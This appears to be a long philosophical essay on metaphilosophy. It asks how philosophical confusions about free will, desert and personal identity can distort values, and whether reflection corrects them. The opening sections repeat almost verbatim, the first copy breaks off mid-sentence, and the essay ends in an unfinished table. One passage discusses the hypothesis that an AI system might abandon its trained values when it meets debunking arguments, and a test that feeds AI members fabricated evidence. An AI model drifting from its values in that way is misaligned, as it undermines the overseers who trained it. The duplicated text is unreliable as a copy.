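# Philosophical Confusion, Flawed Values, and Whether Reflection Can Correct Them

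## What philosophical confusion is and how it can distort values

A philosophical confusion is an error in concepts, presuppositions or reasoning that ordinary observation would not expose. Someone can have all the everyday facts right and still be mistaken about free will, or about what makes her the same person she was ten years ago. Values often depend on such views. A value is flawed if it rests on a mistake, so that its holder would drop or change it if the mistake were corrected. Metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is, how it works and what it can achieve, covers how such mistakes arise and whether thinking harder removes them.

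### A worked case: wanting wrongdoers to suffer

Suppose a burglar beats a shopkeeper and goes to prison, and the shopkeeper's daughter wants him to suffer there. She thinks he deserves it because he chose freely and could have chosen otherwise. Her aim isn't to deter other burglars or keep this one off the street. Philosophers call her view retributivism, which Caruso (2023), in *Rejecting Retributivism*, describes as holding that punishing wrongdoers is good in itself, even where the punishment serves no further purpose.

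The view depends on a kind of responsibility that the philosopher Derk Pereboom calls basic desert. On his definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) adopts, a person responsible in this sense deserves blame just because she did the act while understanding that it was wrong, regardless of any good the blame might do. One way to isolate the idea is to imagine an all-knowing judge who hands out rewards and punishments after death, when punishment can no longer deter, reform or protect anyone. If the burglar should still be treated worse than his victim, only basic desert could justify the difference.

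Sceptics about free will deny that anyone has the control over their actions that basic desert would require. An older argument relied on determinism, the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature make every action inevitable. Few people defend that argument now, largely because many think the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics casts doubt on determinism. Pereboom and Caruso argue that we lack this control whether or not determinism is true. If earlier causes fix the burglar's choice, factors beyond his control settle it, and if chance plays a part, he still doesn't settle it.

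Pereboom supports the claim about earlier causes with an imagined man called Plum. Neuroscientists programme Plum at the start of his life so that he often reasons selfishly, and this reasoning eventually leads him to kill someone. He doesn't act on an irresistible urge, and he has the general ability to govern himself by moral reasons. Many people find it hard to believe that Plum deserves blame. Pereboom then replaces the neuroscientists with ordinary natural causes and asks what has changed. Compatibilists, who think that free will and determinism can both be real, can accept that Plum is responsible after all or look for a relevant difference between a manipulator and an ordinary cause. Neither answer has ended the dispute. Caruso argues that this doubt alone rules out retributive punishment, since anyone who sets out to harm people needs a justification that meets a high standard of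 proof. That argument concerns what a state may do to the burglar, but whether the daughter's wish rests on a mistake still depends on whether the burglar has the free will she thinks he has.

Suppose the sceptics are right and she comes to agree with them. Her wish that he suffer for its own sake loses its justification, but many of her related attitudes can remain. She can still think that beating her father was a terrible thing to do, just as people can call a killer's acts bad while accepting that a brain disease caused them. She can still want the burglar locked up. Pereboom and Caruso compare dangerous offenders with carriers of a dangerous disease, whom we sometimes quarantine although they did nothing to deserve it. On this comparison, nobody may treat the carrier more harshly than safety requires, and we owe him a cure if we have one. Deterrence and moral education also remain possible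 aims, though each has its own problems. On Pereboom's account, even her feelings may partly survive, with sorrow and resolve replacing resentment.

Some philosophers doubt that judging an act can be separated so neatly from blaming the person who did it. Peter van Inwagen, who defends free will, tells of a philosopher who denied in print that moral responsibility exists and then, when someone stole his books, called it "a shoddy thing to do". Van Inwagen thinks nobody can consistently say both. The sceptics reply that the judgment and the blame are separate. P. F. Strawson raised a deeper objection in 1962. He held that blame rests on human attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, and that whether determinism is true is therefore irrelevant to whether we may hold each other responsible. If Strawson is right, determinism gives the daughter no reason to think her resentment is mistaken.

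Whether people's wish to punish depends on a belief in free will is partly a question for psychologists, and their evidence is mixed. In *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries*, Walton, Kirkland and Bastian (2026) asked 8,917 people how much punishment various small wrongs deserved, such as keeping the extra change after a cashier's mistake. Within countries, people with a stronger belief in free will were slightly more punitive. Those one standard deviation higher in belief scored 0.11 points higher on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.18 for religiosity. The paper also reviews earlier experiments in which weakening the belief reduced support for making wrongdoers suffer for its own sake, without necessarily reducing support for punishment that deters or prevents harm. We would expect this pattern if the philosophical analysis were correct.

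A much larger body of experiments points the other way. Genschow, Cracco, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*, pooled 145 of them, 95 unpublished. Texts and statements that argue against free will did lower people's belief in it, but the authors found no evidence of any further effect on attitudes or behaviour. I would not put much weight on this as a test of conviction,

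## What philosophical confusion is and how it can distort values

A philosophical confusion is an error in concepts, presuppositions or reasoning that ordinary observation would not reveal. Someone can have all the everyday facts right and still hold a mistaken view of free will, or of what makes her the same person she was ten years ago. Values often depend on such views. A flawed value is one that depends on a mistake, so that its holder would drop or change it if the mistake were corrected. Metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is, how it works and what it can achieve, covers how such mistakes arise and whether thinking harder corrects them.

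### A worked case: wanting wrongdoers to suffer

Suppose a burglar beats a shopkeeper and goes to prison, and the shopkeeper's daughter wants him to suffer there. She thinks he deserves it because he chose freely to do what he did and could have chosen otherwise. She isn't thinking about deterring other burglars or keeping this one off the street. Philosophers call her view retributivism. *Rejecting Retributivism* (Caruso, 2023) describes it as the view that punishing wrongdoers is good in itself, even when it serves no further purpose.

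The view requires a kind of responsibility that the philosopher Derk Pereboom calls basic desert. On his definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) adopts, a person responsible in this sense deserves blame simply because she did the act while understanding that it was wrong, whether or not the blame does any good. We can isolate the idea by imagining an all-knowing judge who rewards and punishes people after death, when punishment can no longer deter, reform or protect anyone. If the judge should still treat the burglar worse than his victim, only basic desert could justify the difference.

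Sceptics about free will deny that anyone has the control over their actions that basic desert would require. An older argument for this relied on determinism, the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature make every action inevitable. Few people now defend that argument, largely because many think the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics casts doubt on determinism. Pereboom and Caruso argue that we lack this control whether or not determinism is true. If earlier causes fix a burglar's choice, then factors beyond his control settle it, and if chance plays a part, he still doesn't settle it himself.

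Pereboom supports the claim about earlier causes with an imagined man called Plum. Neuroscientists programme Plum at the start of his life so that he often reasons selfishly, and this reasoning eventually leads him to kill someone. He does not act on an irresistible urge, and he has the general ability to govern himself by moral reasons. Many people find it hard to believe that Plum deserves blame. Pereboom then replaces the neuroscientists with ordinary natural causes and asks what has changed. Compatibilists, who think we can have free will even if determinism is true, either accept that Plum is responsible or look for a relevant difference between a manipulator and an ordinary cause, but neither answer has ended the dispute.

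Caruso argues that the doubt alone rules out retributive punishment, since anyone who sets out to harm people needs a justification that meets a high standard of proof. But that argument is about what a state may do to the burglar. Whether the daughter's wish rests on a mistake still depends on whether the burglar has the free will she credits him with.

Suppose the sceptics are right and she comes to agree with them. Her wish that the burglar suffer for its own sake loses its justification, but many of her related attitudes remain. She can still think that beating her father was terrible, just as people can call a killer's acts bad while accepting that a brain disease caused them. She can still want the burglar locked up. Pereboom and Caruso compare dangerous offenders with carriers of a dangerous disease, whom we sometimes quarantine although they did nothing to deserve it. Nobody may treat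 the carrier more harshly than safety requires, and fairness suggests trying to cure him. She can also still aim at deterrence and moral education, though each has its own problems. On Pereboom's account, even her feelings may partly survive, with sorrow and resolve replacing resentment.

Not everyone thinks the value can be divided so neatly. Peter van Inwagen, who defends free will, tells of a philosopher who denied moral responsibility in print and then, when someone stole his books, called it "a shoddy thing to do". Van Inwagen thinks nobody can consistently say both. The sceptics reply that we can judge an act without blaming the person who did it. P. F. Strawson raised a deeper objection in 1962. He held that blame rests on human attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, so whether we may hold each other responsible doesn't depend on whether determinism is true. If Strawson is right,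 determinism gives the daughter no reason to think her resentment rests on a mistake.

The psychological evidence is mixed on whether people's wish to punish depends on a belief in free will. In *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries*, Walton, Kirkland and Bastian (2026) asked 8,917 people how much punishment various small wrongs deserved, such as keeping the extra change after a cashier's mistake. Within countries, people with a stronger belief in free will were slightly more punitive. Those one standard deviation higher in belief scored 0.11 points higher on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.18 for religiosity. They also review earlier experiments in which weakening the belief reduced support for suffering for its own sake, without necessarily reducing support for punishment that deters or prevents harm, as one would expect if the sceptics' analysis of the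 value were correct.

A larger pool of experiments gives less support. *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Messages arguing against free will lowered people's belief in it, but the analysis found no evidence of further effects. Someone who reads a few pages by Francis Crick and then reports less belief in free will on a questionnaire has hardly worked through the argument, so the result doesn't show that the wish to punish would survive real conviction. Still, perhaps many people first want wrongdoers to suffer and only then find metaphysics to justify it. If so, their wish never depended on the mistaken belief, and correcting that belief wouldn't remove it.

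### Confusion, factual error and taste

If a camera shows a different man leaving the shop, the daughter has made a factual error, which the recording can correct. But no recording could show whether the man who did it deserves to suffer. Factual and philosophical errors are not entirely separate, because physics bears on determinism. On Pereboom's argument, though, she would be wrong that he deserves to suffer whether or not determinism is true, and seeing that takes reasoning about what desert requires.

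Differences of taste involve no philosophical confusion to remove. One person loves coriander and another can't stand it, but neither preference depends on a claim that could turn out false.

Philosophical errors are hard to remove partly because there is no agreed way to check for them. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Wei Dai, who writes about philosophy and AI on the forum LessWrong, describes philosophy as what people do with confusing questions that they have no established method for answering. He connects it with unfamiliar cases. When people meet one, they can sometimes notice that it is new to them and feel confused, whereas a machine-learning system would extrapolate more or less at random. But philosophy is very slow, and people have worked on some of its problems for hundreds or thousands of years without a final answer. In mathematics, a proof can settle an argument. Dai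 would like us to understand "doing philosophy" at least as well as we understand doing mathematics or science. One reader replied that he expects too much, because philosophy is good at posing questions and breaking them up for other fields, but bad at answering them.

AI alignment is the attempt to build AI systems whose aims and conduct fit human values. Philosophical error matters to alignment because a powerful system might adopt people's mistakes or add its own. Dai expects that a system guided by wrong philosophical ideas would probably waste an astronomical amount of the future's potential.

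### Three routes from a confusion to a flawed value

The simplest way confusion can distort values is through a false presupposition. The claim "He deserves to suffer" presupposes that the burglar had a certain power over his choice. The daughter understands well enough what having that power would mean, and if he lacks it, she knows what to give up.

The problem is harder when the central concept in a value matches nothing in the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes this problem for artificial agents. An agent uses a model of what exists, its ontology, to predict the results of its actions, and its goal may refer to things in that model. If the agent replaces the model, its goal may no longer be well defined, and then it cannot plan until it resolves this ontological crisis.

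Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) describes a robot that collects loose change around its owner's house. The robot's model of the world contains coins, furniture, people and pets. A prankster upgrades the model to particle physics, and the robot crashes because its utility function (the rule that scores how good each outcome is) is defined in terms of coins, and the new model contains only particles. The utility function *U* scores every state of the old model, so to score a state *n* of the new one, the robot needs a translation *t* from new states to old ones. It can then compute *U*(*t*(*n*)). One reader of the post pointed out that many translations would work. They could all match on the coins in the house and differ on everything else.

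Dai thinks people are in a similar position. Our everyday models treat Self, Other People and Dumb Matter as basic kinds of thing, and a person can be selfish simply by giving special treatment to the object labeled "SELF". Physics contains no such label. Suppose a machine scans a woman, takes her body apart and builds two exact copies in two rooms. Beforehand, she cares about her own future in a way she cares about nobody else's. Both copies remember her childhood, so it is unclear which of them she should have been saving money for. She had assumed that exactly one later person would be her, and a complete physical description of both rooms wouldn't tell her how to extend her concern to this case. She might decide to care about both copies, or neither, or about anyone according to how much they resemble her, and these are different values. Rules about other people can fail in the same way.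 A commenter on the post asked how someone who wants to weigh everyone's views equally should treat minds running as software. If such minds can copy themselves, "one person, one vote" no longer has a clear meaning.

So far people have coped by keeping the old model and using physics when they need it. Dai calls this rather clever, but doubts that it would work in a world with vast numbers of copies or with merged minds. He also takes seriously the possibility that no principled translation exists, because evolution put our everyday models together haphazardly, and that some nihilism would then be legitimate. Some of his readers were less worried. One remarked that he has no difficulty eating apples after learning that they consist of atoms. Another argued that our everyday model already gets its contents from the world, so a person can go from the world to the model and then from the model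 to values. That seems right for apples, but it doesn't help much with the woman and her copies, because the process that normally puts the label "SELF" on one body doesn't pick out a single body when there are two.

The remaining route is a bad inference from a principle to a case. The shopkeeper's son accepts the sceptics' view that nobody deserves to suffer, and concludes that the prison must let the burglar go. But his principle concerns desert, and there may be other grounds for confining someone, as there are for quarantine. He has wrongly inferred "nothing could justify this" from "he doesn't deserve this", so he now opposes all confinement. The inference would fail even if he were right about free will and clear about every concept involved.

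Real cases can be hard to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some sceptics consider basic desert incoherent. If they are right, the daughter has no clear idea of the power she thinks the burglar has, and her trouble is closer to the copied woman's than it first appeared.

### Reflection and reflective equilibrium

Whatever causes such errors, the usual remedy is reflection, which means deliberately testing one's judgements against each other, against arguments and against facts. Moral philosophers mostly use a method John Rawls named reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a person who starts from her considered judgements, which are those she makes when she is reasonably well informed, is not frightened or upset, and has nothing to gain from the answer. The daughter's judgements on the night of the attack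 would not qualify. The person then looks for general principles that fit her considered judgements, and adjusts both the principles and the judgements until they agree.

When a judgement conflicts with a principle, a person can revise either one. A judge may feel that a violent man whom she can never safely release should live in a bare cell without visitors. But she also accepts the principle that society may harm a dangerous person only as far as protection requires. The bare cell protects nobody, so she keeps the principle and gives up the judgement, which philosophers call biting the bullet. Someone else may think punishment is right whenever it reduces crime, but still be unable, on reflection, to accept a sheriff hanging an innocent man to prevent a deadly riot. That person has to change the principle, perhaps by adding that only the guilty may be punished.

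How much this can correct depends on what the person considers. In narrow reflective equilibrium, she matches principles to the judgements she already has and smooths out a few irregularities. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* compares the result to a grammar, which describes how a speaker already talks. The daughter would end up with a more consistent retributivism without ever considering free will. In wide reflective equilibrium, she would also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories, including theories of free will and personal identity. She might then notice her presupposition, and she may end up with convictions far from those she began with.

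Someone who hates prisons might adopt scepticism about free will because it implies that prisons are wrong, and then argue in a circle by citing that scepticism to support his hatred. The philosopher Norman Daniels tried to prevent this by requiring that a background theory rest at least partly on judgements other than the ones it is used to support. People can also easily keep their beliefs coherent by ignoring whatever conflicts with them.

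In its pure form, the wide method requires a person to consider every relevant principle and argument, which nobody can do. This leads to the idea of an idealisation procedure, which is a specified way of improving a person or group, for example through more facts, time, coherence or discussion. The resulting values, called the person's or group's idealised values, then count as authoritative. Whether they deserve that authority is disputed, and part of the dispute is about what it means to correct a value at all.

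### What "corrected" means

Suppose the daughter spends a year reading about free will and then no longer wants the burglar to suffer. A moral realist thinks that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes. On this view, the reading corrected her value only if wrongdoers don't deserve to suffer. If they do, it led her into error, however careful and coherent her thinking was. A realist can also call a value flawed simply because it is false, even if no amount of reflection would change its holder's mind.

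An idealising subjectivist thinks that what you should value depends on what an idealised version of you would value. On this view, the daughter has corrected herself if her idealised self would also have lost the wish. If her neighbour's idealised self would keep it, as it might, neither of them is in error. Much depends on how one defines the idealised self, since the daughter might keep the wish if she only learned more facts but lose it if she also heard more arguments.

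Someone who thinks there are no facts about which values are right can still say that the daughter corrected a mistake, if she once believed that the burglar had a power he lacked and then gave up that belief. On this view, though, the change in what she wants is only a change, which she may or may not welcome given her other values.

The three views differ most if she becomes a thorough sceptic about free will and still wants him to suffer. A realist who rejects retribution will say she still has something to correct. A subjectivist has to ask whether the wish would also survive idealisation. On the view that there is no fact to get right, her only mistake was about free will, and she has already corrected it.

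## Explanations of how philosophical reasoning goes wrong

Whether more thinking would help the shopkeeper's daughter depends on what went wrong. A short conversation might correct a misunderstood word, but if evolution gave her the wish to see burglars suffer, she could think for years and only find cleverer reasons for it. Philosophers and others have explained philosophical error in at least six ways. These explanations are mostly compatible, since people can go wrong in more than one way, but they differ greatly on how much reflection can help.

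### Kant: illusions that outlast their diagnosis

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant traced some errors to the way we look for explanations. When we find the cause of something, we ask what caused that, and so on. Kant approved of this as a rule for inquiry. But he thought we naturally and unavoidably move from the rule "keep looking for earlier conditions" to the claim that a complete series of them exists, and he called the result transcendental illusion.

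One of Kant's examples is the question of whether the world had a beginning. Suppose it didn't. Then an infinite series of past states has been completed by now, and Kant thought that nothing could complete an infinite series step by step. So the world must have begun. Now suppose it did begin. Before that there was only empty time, and no moment of empty time differs from any other in a way that could explain why the world started then. So it can't have begun. Kant concluded that both arguments falsely assume that the world exists as a complete whole independently of our experience of it, and so must have either a finite or an infinite past.

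Kant found a similar conflict over free will. It seems that some cause must start a series of events by itself, or no explanation would ever be complete, but it also seems that every event must have an earlier cause. He answered that both may be true, the first of things as they are in themselves and the second of things as we experience them.

Understanding these arguments doesn't make the illusion go away. Kant compared it to the moon, which looks larger near the horizon even to an astronomer who knows that it isn't. If the daughter's belief in basic desert is an illusion of this kind, she might reject it and still feel, for the rest of her life, that the burglar deserves punishment. Reflection would let her correct for the feeling without getting rid of it. Kant would have objected to this application, because he was a retributivist who thought that a society about to dissolve itself should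 first execute any murderers still in its prisons.

Bertrand Russell objected in 1914 that Kant had misunderstood infinity. Mathematicians can define an infinite collection by a rule, without counting through it, and an infinite past would have no first moment from which to start counting. If Russell is right, half of Kant's contradiction disappears, and the age of the world may simply be a hard question for cosmologists. Unsolved questions can be hard to distinguish from unanswerable ones, so anyone who calls a question an illusion risks making this mistake.

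### Wittgenstein: misleading grammar

Ludwig Wittgenstein blamed philosophical confusion on language, because sentences that look alike can have very different uses and we expect them to work the same way. In the *Blue Book*, which he dictated to his Cambridge students in 1933 and 1934, he discusses Augustine's puzzle about how anyone can measure time. The past is gone, the future isn't here yet, and the present has no length, so there seems to be nothing to measure.

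Wittgenstein thought Augustine pictured measuring time as measuring a length. To measure a plank, we lay a ruler along it, so both ends have to be there. But to measure a sermon, we look at a clock when the preacher starts and again when he stops, so the beginning and the end don't have to be present together. Describing how people use clocks removes the puzzle without a theory of time.

Talk about punishment may mislead us in a similar way. We say that a burglar must pay for what he did, or that he owes a debt to society. A customer who pays a shopkeeper gives him money, but a burglar who robbed the shop and "pays" by suffering in a cell gives the shopkeeper nothing back. Someone who felt that suffering must settle an account might lose that feeling by comparing how we use "pay" in a shop and in a court.

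Wittgenstein hoped for more from this method than Kant did. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he wanted philosophical problems to disappear completely, leaving no illusion like the moon that still looks large to the astronomer. But each confusion needs its own treatment, and people who keep speaking the same language will run into new ones. On his view, someone who reflects by building a theory of desert will probably become more confused.

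But a description of how people use words doesn't show whether what they say is true. The daughter's statement that the burglar deserves to suffer is good English whether or not it is true. Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, makes a related complaint about the "linguistic turn", the twentieth-century habit of treating philosophical problems as problems about language. In *Heuristics* (2023), a draft book chapter, he argues that philosophers have looked for linguistic solutions to problems about knowledge.

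### Chalmers: disputes about words

People can also argue at length because they use the same words in different ways. In an example from William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and people argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once the people arguing draw this distinction, they have nothing left to disagree about.

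The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when the parties disagree about what some expression in it means and the dispute arises wholly from that disagreement. People often can't define their own words, so he offers a test that doesn't require definitions:

1. Bar the suspect word.
2. Ask the parties to find a sentence without it that they still disagree about, where this disagreement is part of the original dispute.
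3. If they find one, and the new disagreement isn't itself verbal, the original dispute was about more than words. If they can't find one, it was probably verbal.

If the new sentence contains another suspect word, the two sides can bar that word too and repeat the test. As a rough guide, the new disagreement is part of the old one if settling it either way would lead reasonable people to settle the old one the same way. A disagreement doesn't count if it matters only because it affects how the barred word should be used, so a disagreement about whether to trust the dictionary wouldn't count.

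Suppose two jurors disagree about whether a burglar is morally responsible for beating someone. We bar the word "responsible" and near-synonyms such as "blameworthy", then ask each juror whether it would be good for him to suffer in prison if his suffering protected nobody, deterred nobody and taught him nothing. If one says yes and the other no, they have a real moral disagreement. But they may both say no, and also agree that he acted on his own reasons, that he should stay in prison while he is dangerous, and that he should try to make amends. They are then arguing only about the word if one of them calls such a man responsible while the other reserves "responsible" for people who deserve to suffer.

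Chalmers thinks the philosophical debate about free will is verbal between some pairs of people and not between others. He suggests that P. F. Strawson and his son Galen Strawson really disagree about moral responsibility. J. J. C. Smart and Pereboom may agree about responsibility and differ only over whether to call what we have "free will". Van Inwagen thinks it matters a lot whether people could have done otherwise, so he might still have something to argue about after we bar the term "free will".

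The test can fail when a language has too few words. If a language has only one moral word, "good", and we bar it, its speakers can't state a moral disagreement even if they have one. Chalmers thinks such failures are rare in English and happen only with words for especially basic concepts. Some moral words may well be of that kind. If our jurors also had to give up "deserve", "should", "good" and "right", they might have no words left to state a disagreement, but that wouldn't prove that they agreed.

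Another objection is that a dispute about a word may be worth having. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, argue that people who mean different things by a word may be disagreeing about which concept to use. They discuss R. M. Hare's case of a missionary who meets cannibals whose word for "good" applies to people who collect many scalps. The missionary and the cannibals apply the word by different standards, but surely they disagree about how to live. Chalmers accepts that some disputes about words matter, because calling an act "torture" or "terrorism" can change how people respond to it. Our jurors' choice of word could matter too, if a "responsible" burglar gets a longer sentence. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, points out that the right response to a merely verbal dispute seems to be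 to declare it over. Wrongly calling a dispute merely verbal could therefore end an argument that people needed to have.

Reflection should work well and quickly when confusion is purely verbal. Otherwise, the test only shows more clearly what people disagree about. This will often be the result. In *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, Chalmers says he thinks more philosophical disputes are substantive than Rudolf Carnap did. Carnap tried to dissolve even the mind–body problem as a verbal dispute.

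### Williamson: heuristics and overfitting

People who use words in the same way may still reason from false judgements about cases. Williamson's *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024) attributes much of this error to heuristics, which are rules of thumb that give quick, easy and mostly correct answers. For example, sniffing food to check whether it has gone off is much quicker and easier than sending it to a laboratory, but food can go off without smelling bad. We also use heuristics when we think about imaginary cases, usually without noticing. When a heuristic gives a wrong answer, the answer can seem so obvious that philosophers call it an intuition or a conceptual truth and reject any theory that conflicts with it.

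Williamson calls one of these rules the persistence heuristic and sums it up as "Small changes don't matter". Suppose you read that Mary was in London when a man wolf-whistled at her, and that she took a step towards him and slapped him. You will assume she was still in London when she slapped him, though her step could have taken her over the city boundary. The heuristic is nearly always right, and we couldn't manage without it, because nobody can keep rechecking everything. We become more careful when we know a boundary is close, for example if the story says that Mary lives right on the edge of London.

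With vague words, we don't know where the boundary is, so nothing warns us. Take away one grain from a heap of sand and you still seem to have a heap. This suggests a general principle:

- 10,000 grains make a heap.
- For any number *n*, if *n* grains make a heap, then *n* − 1 grains make a heap.
- So, after 9,999 steps, one grain makes a heap.

The conclusion is absurd, yet the principle seems right at every step. The argument is unsound even if the principle fails at only one of the 9,999 steps, which would make it 99.99 per cent reliable. A judge could make the same mistake. One extra day never seems to make a fair sentence unfair, so she might conclude that if thirty days is fair, thirty years is too.

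Theorists overfit when they try to accommodate wrong answers. The term comes from statistics. Suppose someone measures a growing plant ten times, with small errors. A straight line will miss most of the points slightly. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through all of them, but only by fitting the errors too, so it will probably predict the next measurement badly. Similarly, philosophers who treat the heap principle as a fact about the meaning of "heap" may decide that the concept is defective, or change the laws of logic to avoid the absurd conclusion. Williamson thinks the principle is only a slightly unreliable rule of thumb, so logic doesn't need to change.

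Some heuristics even produce contradictory judgements. To judge a sentence of the form "If A, then C", we usually suppose A and ask whether C follows. Suppose A is a mathematical claim that is inconsistent in a way we haven't noticed. Anything follows from an inconsistent claim, so from A we can both prove and refute C, and by this heuristic we should both accept and reject "If A, then C". No theory of "if" can fit all the judgements the heuristic produces, so a philosopher who finds a counterexample to such a theory can't simply assume that the theory is wrong.

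Williamson keeps ordinary logic, and the philosopher Daniel Greco points out in *Biting Bullets* that this commits him to a single hair, perhaps number 32,207, that marks the boundary between being bald and not being bald. Many people find this harder to accept than a change in logic. One reader of the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2025) also thought overfitting was a very rough description of what philosophers of language do.

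I think a bigger worry is that a philosopher could use talk of heuristics to dismiss any judgement he dislikes. Williamson sets some limits by requiring a proposed heuristic to be simple, quick and useful, and by leaving it to experimental psychologists to determine whether people actually use it. But his chapter mostly leaves the experiments for later. Until someone does them, a retributivist could say that sceptics about free will are misled by a heuristic when they consider Plum, and the sceptics could say the same of retributivists when they consider the daughter.

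If Williamson is right, ordinary reflection won't do much to correct our errors. We can't easily tell when we are using a heuristic, and someone who thinks up more cases will judge them with the same heuristics. Reflective equilibrium may even make matters worse, since people will fit their principles to their false judgements. Williamson is also wary of conscious deliberation in his own life. When he weighs the pros and cons of a decision, he notices how easily he could rig the result in favour of what he already wanted. Still, he isn't a sceptic. He thinks philosophy is a science like others, and scientists have learned to work with unreliable data. When two judgements conflict, at least one is false, and we can look for the heuristic that produced the error.

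### Evolutionary debunking

Some of our moral judgements may come from natural selection. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, illustrate why this might matter with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. In it, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by luck, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. In evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection plays the role of the pill. The premises are that selection strongly shaped some of our values and that it doesn't track moral truth. The conclusion is that we aren't justified in holding those values.

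Peter Singer used this kind of argument in 2005 against some common intuitions about killing. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people think you may switch it to a side track, where it will kill one person instead. They also think you may not push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop it, though this too would kill one person and save five. Singer argued that for most of our evolutionary history, people could hurt each other only at close range, by hitting or pushing, so we react strongly to pushing and hardly at all to pulling a switch. He held that it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago or became possible only recently, and concluded that we should ignore the reaction to pushing.

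Sharon Street made a more ambitious argument in 2006, against moral realism. If realists are right, but natural selection shaped our values without regard to the moral truths, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if our values had ended up anywhere near those truths. A realist could reply that our ancestors survived because they grasped moral truths, but there is a simpler explanation for why parents care about their children. Parents who did so left more descendants, and moral truth adds nothing to that explanation. Street concluded that moral truth depends on our attitudes, which would remove the coincidence.

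The usual reply is that such arguments prove too much, since selection also shaped our eyes, our memory and our ability to count, which we still trust. Defenders can answer that someone who miscounted the lions near her camp would often have died, so selection favoured accuracy about lions. It is much harder to say how accuracy about moral truth would have helped anyone. But Singer still has a problem, because he wants to keep the judgement that suffering is bad, and creatures who hated pain surely left more descendants than creatures who didn't mind it. He has to explain why an evolutionary origin discredits the judgement about pushing but not the one about suffering.

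Dale and Saad therefore separate local arguments, which concern particular values, from global ones, which concern all values or all of morality. Philosophers have directed local arguments at egoism, the belief that humans matter more than other animals, moral rules that forbid some acts whatever the consequences, and retribution. The argument about retribution applies to the daughter. People who reliably hit back were probably dangerous to attack, so selection could have produced her wish whether or not burglars deserve to suffer. Global arguments would have the most drastic consequences, but Dale and Saad think they are arguably the least plausible. If accepting an argument would mean giving up a huge part of what you believe, it may be more reasonable to reject the argument.

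How much reflection can help depends on how many of a person's values the argument discredits. If it discredits only the wish for retribution, the daughter can correct that wish using her other values. But suppose someone argues that all our values are mistaken and that we know of no way to improve them. She might respond by deciding to follow whatever moral theory is true. As Dale and Saad point out, though, this decision is itself a value judgement, so the argument applies to it too. If her starting values are bad enough, careful reasoning can't correct them.

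Evolutionary facts can undermine some people's values even on a view like Street's. Suppose what is right depends on which of our attitudes would survive careful reflection with full information. If a man believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would drop the belief if he learned how it evolved, then the evolutionary facts are evidence against it by his own standards.

Dale and Saad raise this because they worry about how AI systems will respond to debunking arguments. A system might learn good values in training, then change them when it first meets such an argument in use. Training it to accept the right arguments is also risky. A system that learns to reject speciesism because of its tribal origins might go on to reject the importance of friends and family. Dale and Saad would rather a system change its values too little than too much, because people can correct that later. They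 suggest a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks, which acts only when a large share of its members agree. To test it, researchers could invent evidence that our belief that early death is bad evolved for reasons unrelated to any moral truth. They could then ask the members to vote on whether to kill a fictional person, whom the members believe to be real, in return for a slightly bigger budget. If the rules require unanimity, one vote against the killing would be enough for the parliament to pass the test.

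### Status and missing feedback

People may also hold moral views because others reward them for it. Wei Dai thinks that competition for status drives human morality by default. People compete over some feature of their group's values, often one that became prominent by historical accident, and the competition pushes that feature to extremes. Dai described this in a 2021 post, *Morality is Scary*, and restated the idea in a later comment, *Metaethics and Metaphilosophy as AI Alignment's Central Philosophical Problems*.

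His example is filial piety in China. Caring for one's parents is good, but nobody stands out for it if everybody does it. A son has to give up more than his neighbours to be admired, and then they have to catch up. Dai says people eventually held up as a moral example someone who had cut off a piece of his own flesh to make a medicinal broth for a sick parent. Each step would have felt like moral progress to the people involved.

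The desire for status can't be the whole problem, and the lack of feedback seems to me to explain more of why philosophical reasoning goes wrong. Mathematicians want status as much as anyone, but one who announces a false proof will probably lose some when a colleague finds the gap, and an engineer whose bridge falls down loses more. Someone with a false view about desert can't be proved wrong by an experiment, and he can go on winning admirers for that view all his life. The lack of feedback also explains why clever people aren't safe from such errors, since they can do well in a philosophical community by defending whatever its members happen to admire.

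One objection to Dai's account is that "status" can explain anything. If people had become less devoted to their parents, one could say that they were competing to look independent. The account would be more convincing if it predicted which values a group will exaggerate and how far, but it doesn't do so yet. Explaining a view by status also gives no reason to think the view is false, since people can win admiration for being right. And Dai overstates his case when he suggests that careful, sceptical philosophy may exist only in English-speaking countries. Indian logicians, for example, spent centuries attacking each other's arguments in great detail.

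Dai could still be right about most people. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he writes that the vast majority have no interest in reasoning carefully about what they ought to value, and play status games about other things instead. If so, good methods of reflection will mainly help the few people who want to use them. The son in Dai's example might reflect sincerely and decide only that he should have cut off a larger piece. Reflection would work better in a group that admired people for finding their own mistakes, but the group would still need a way to tell real mistakes from unpopular opinions.

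| Explanation | Where the error comes from | Predicted effect of reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Transcendental illusion | Treating a rule for inquiry as a fact about the world | People can stop believing the error, but it keeps its appeal |
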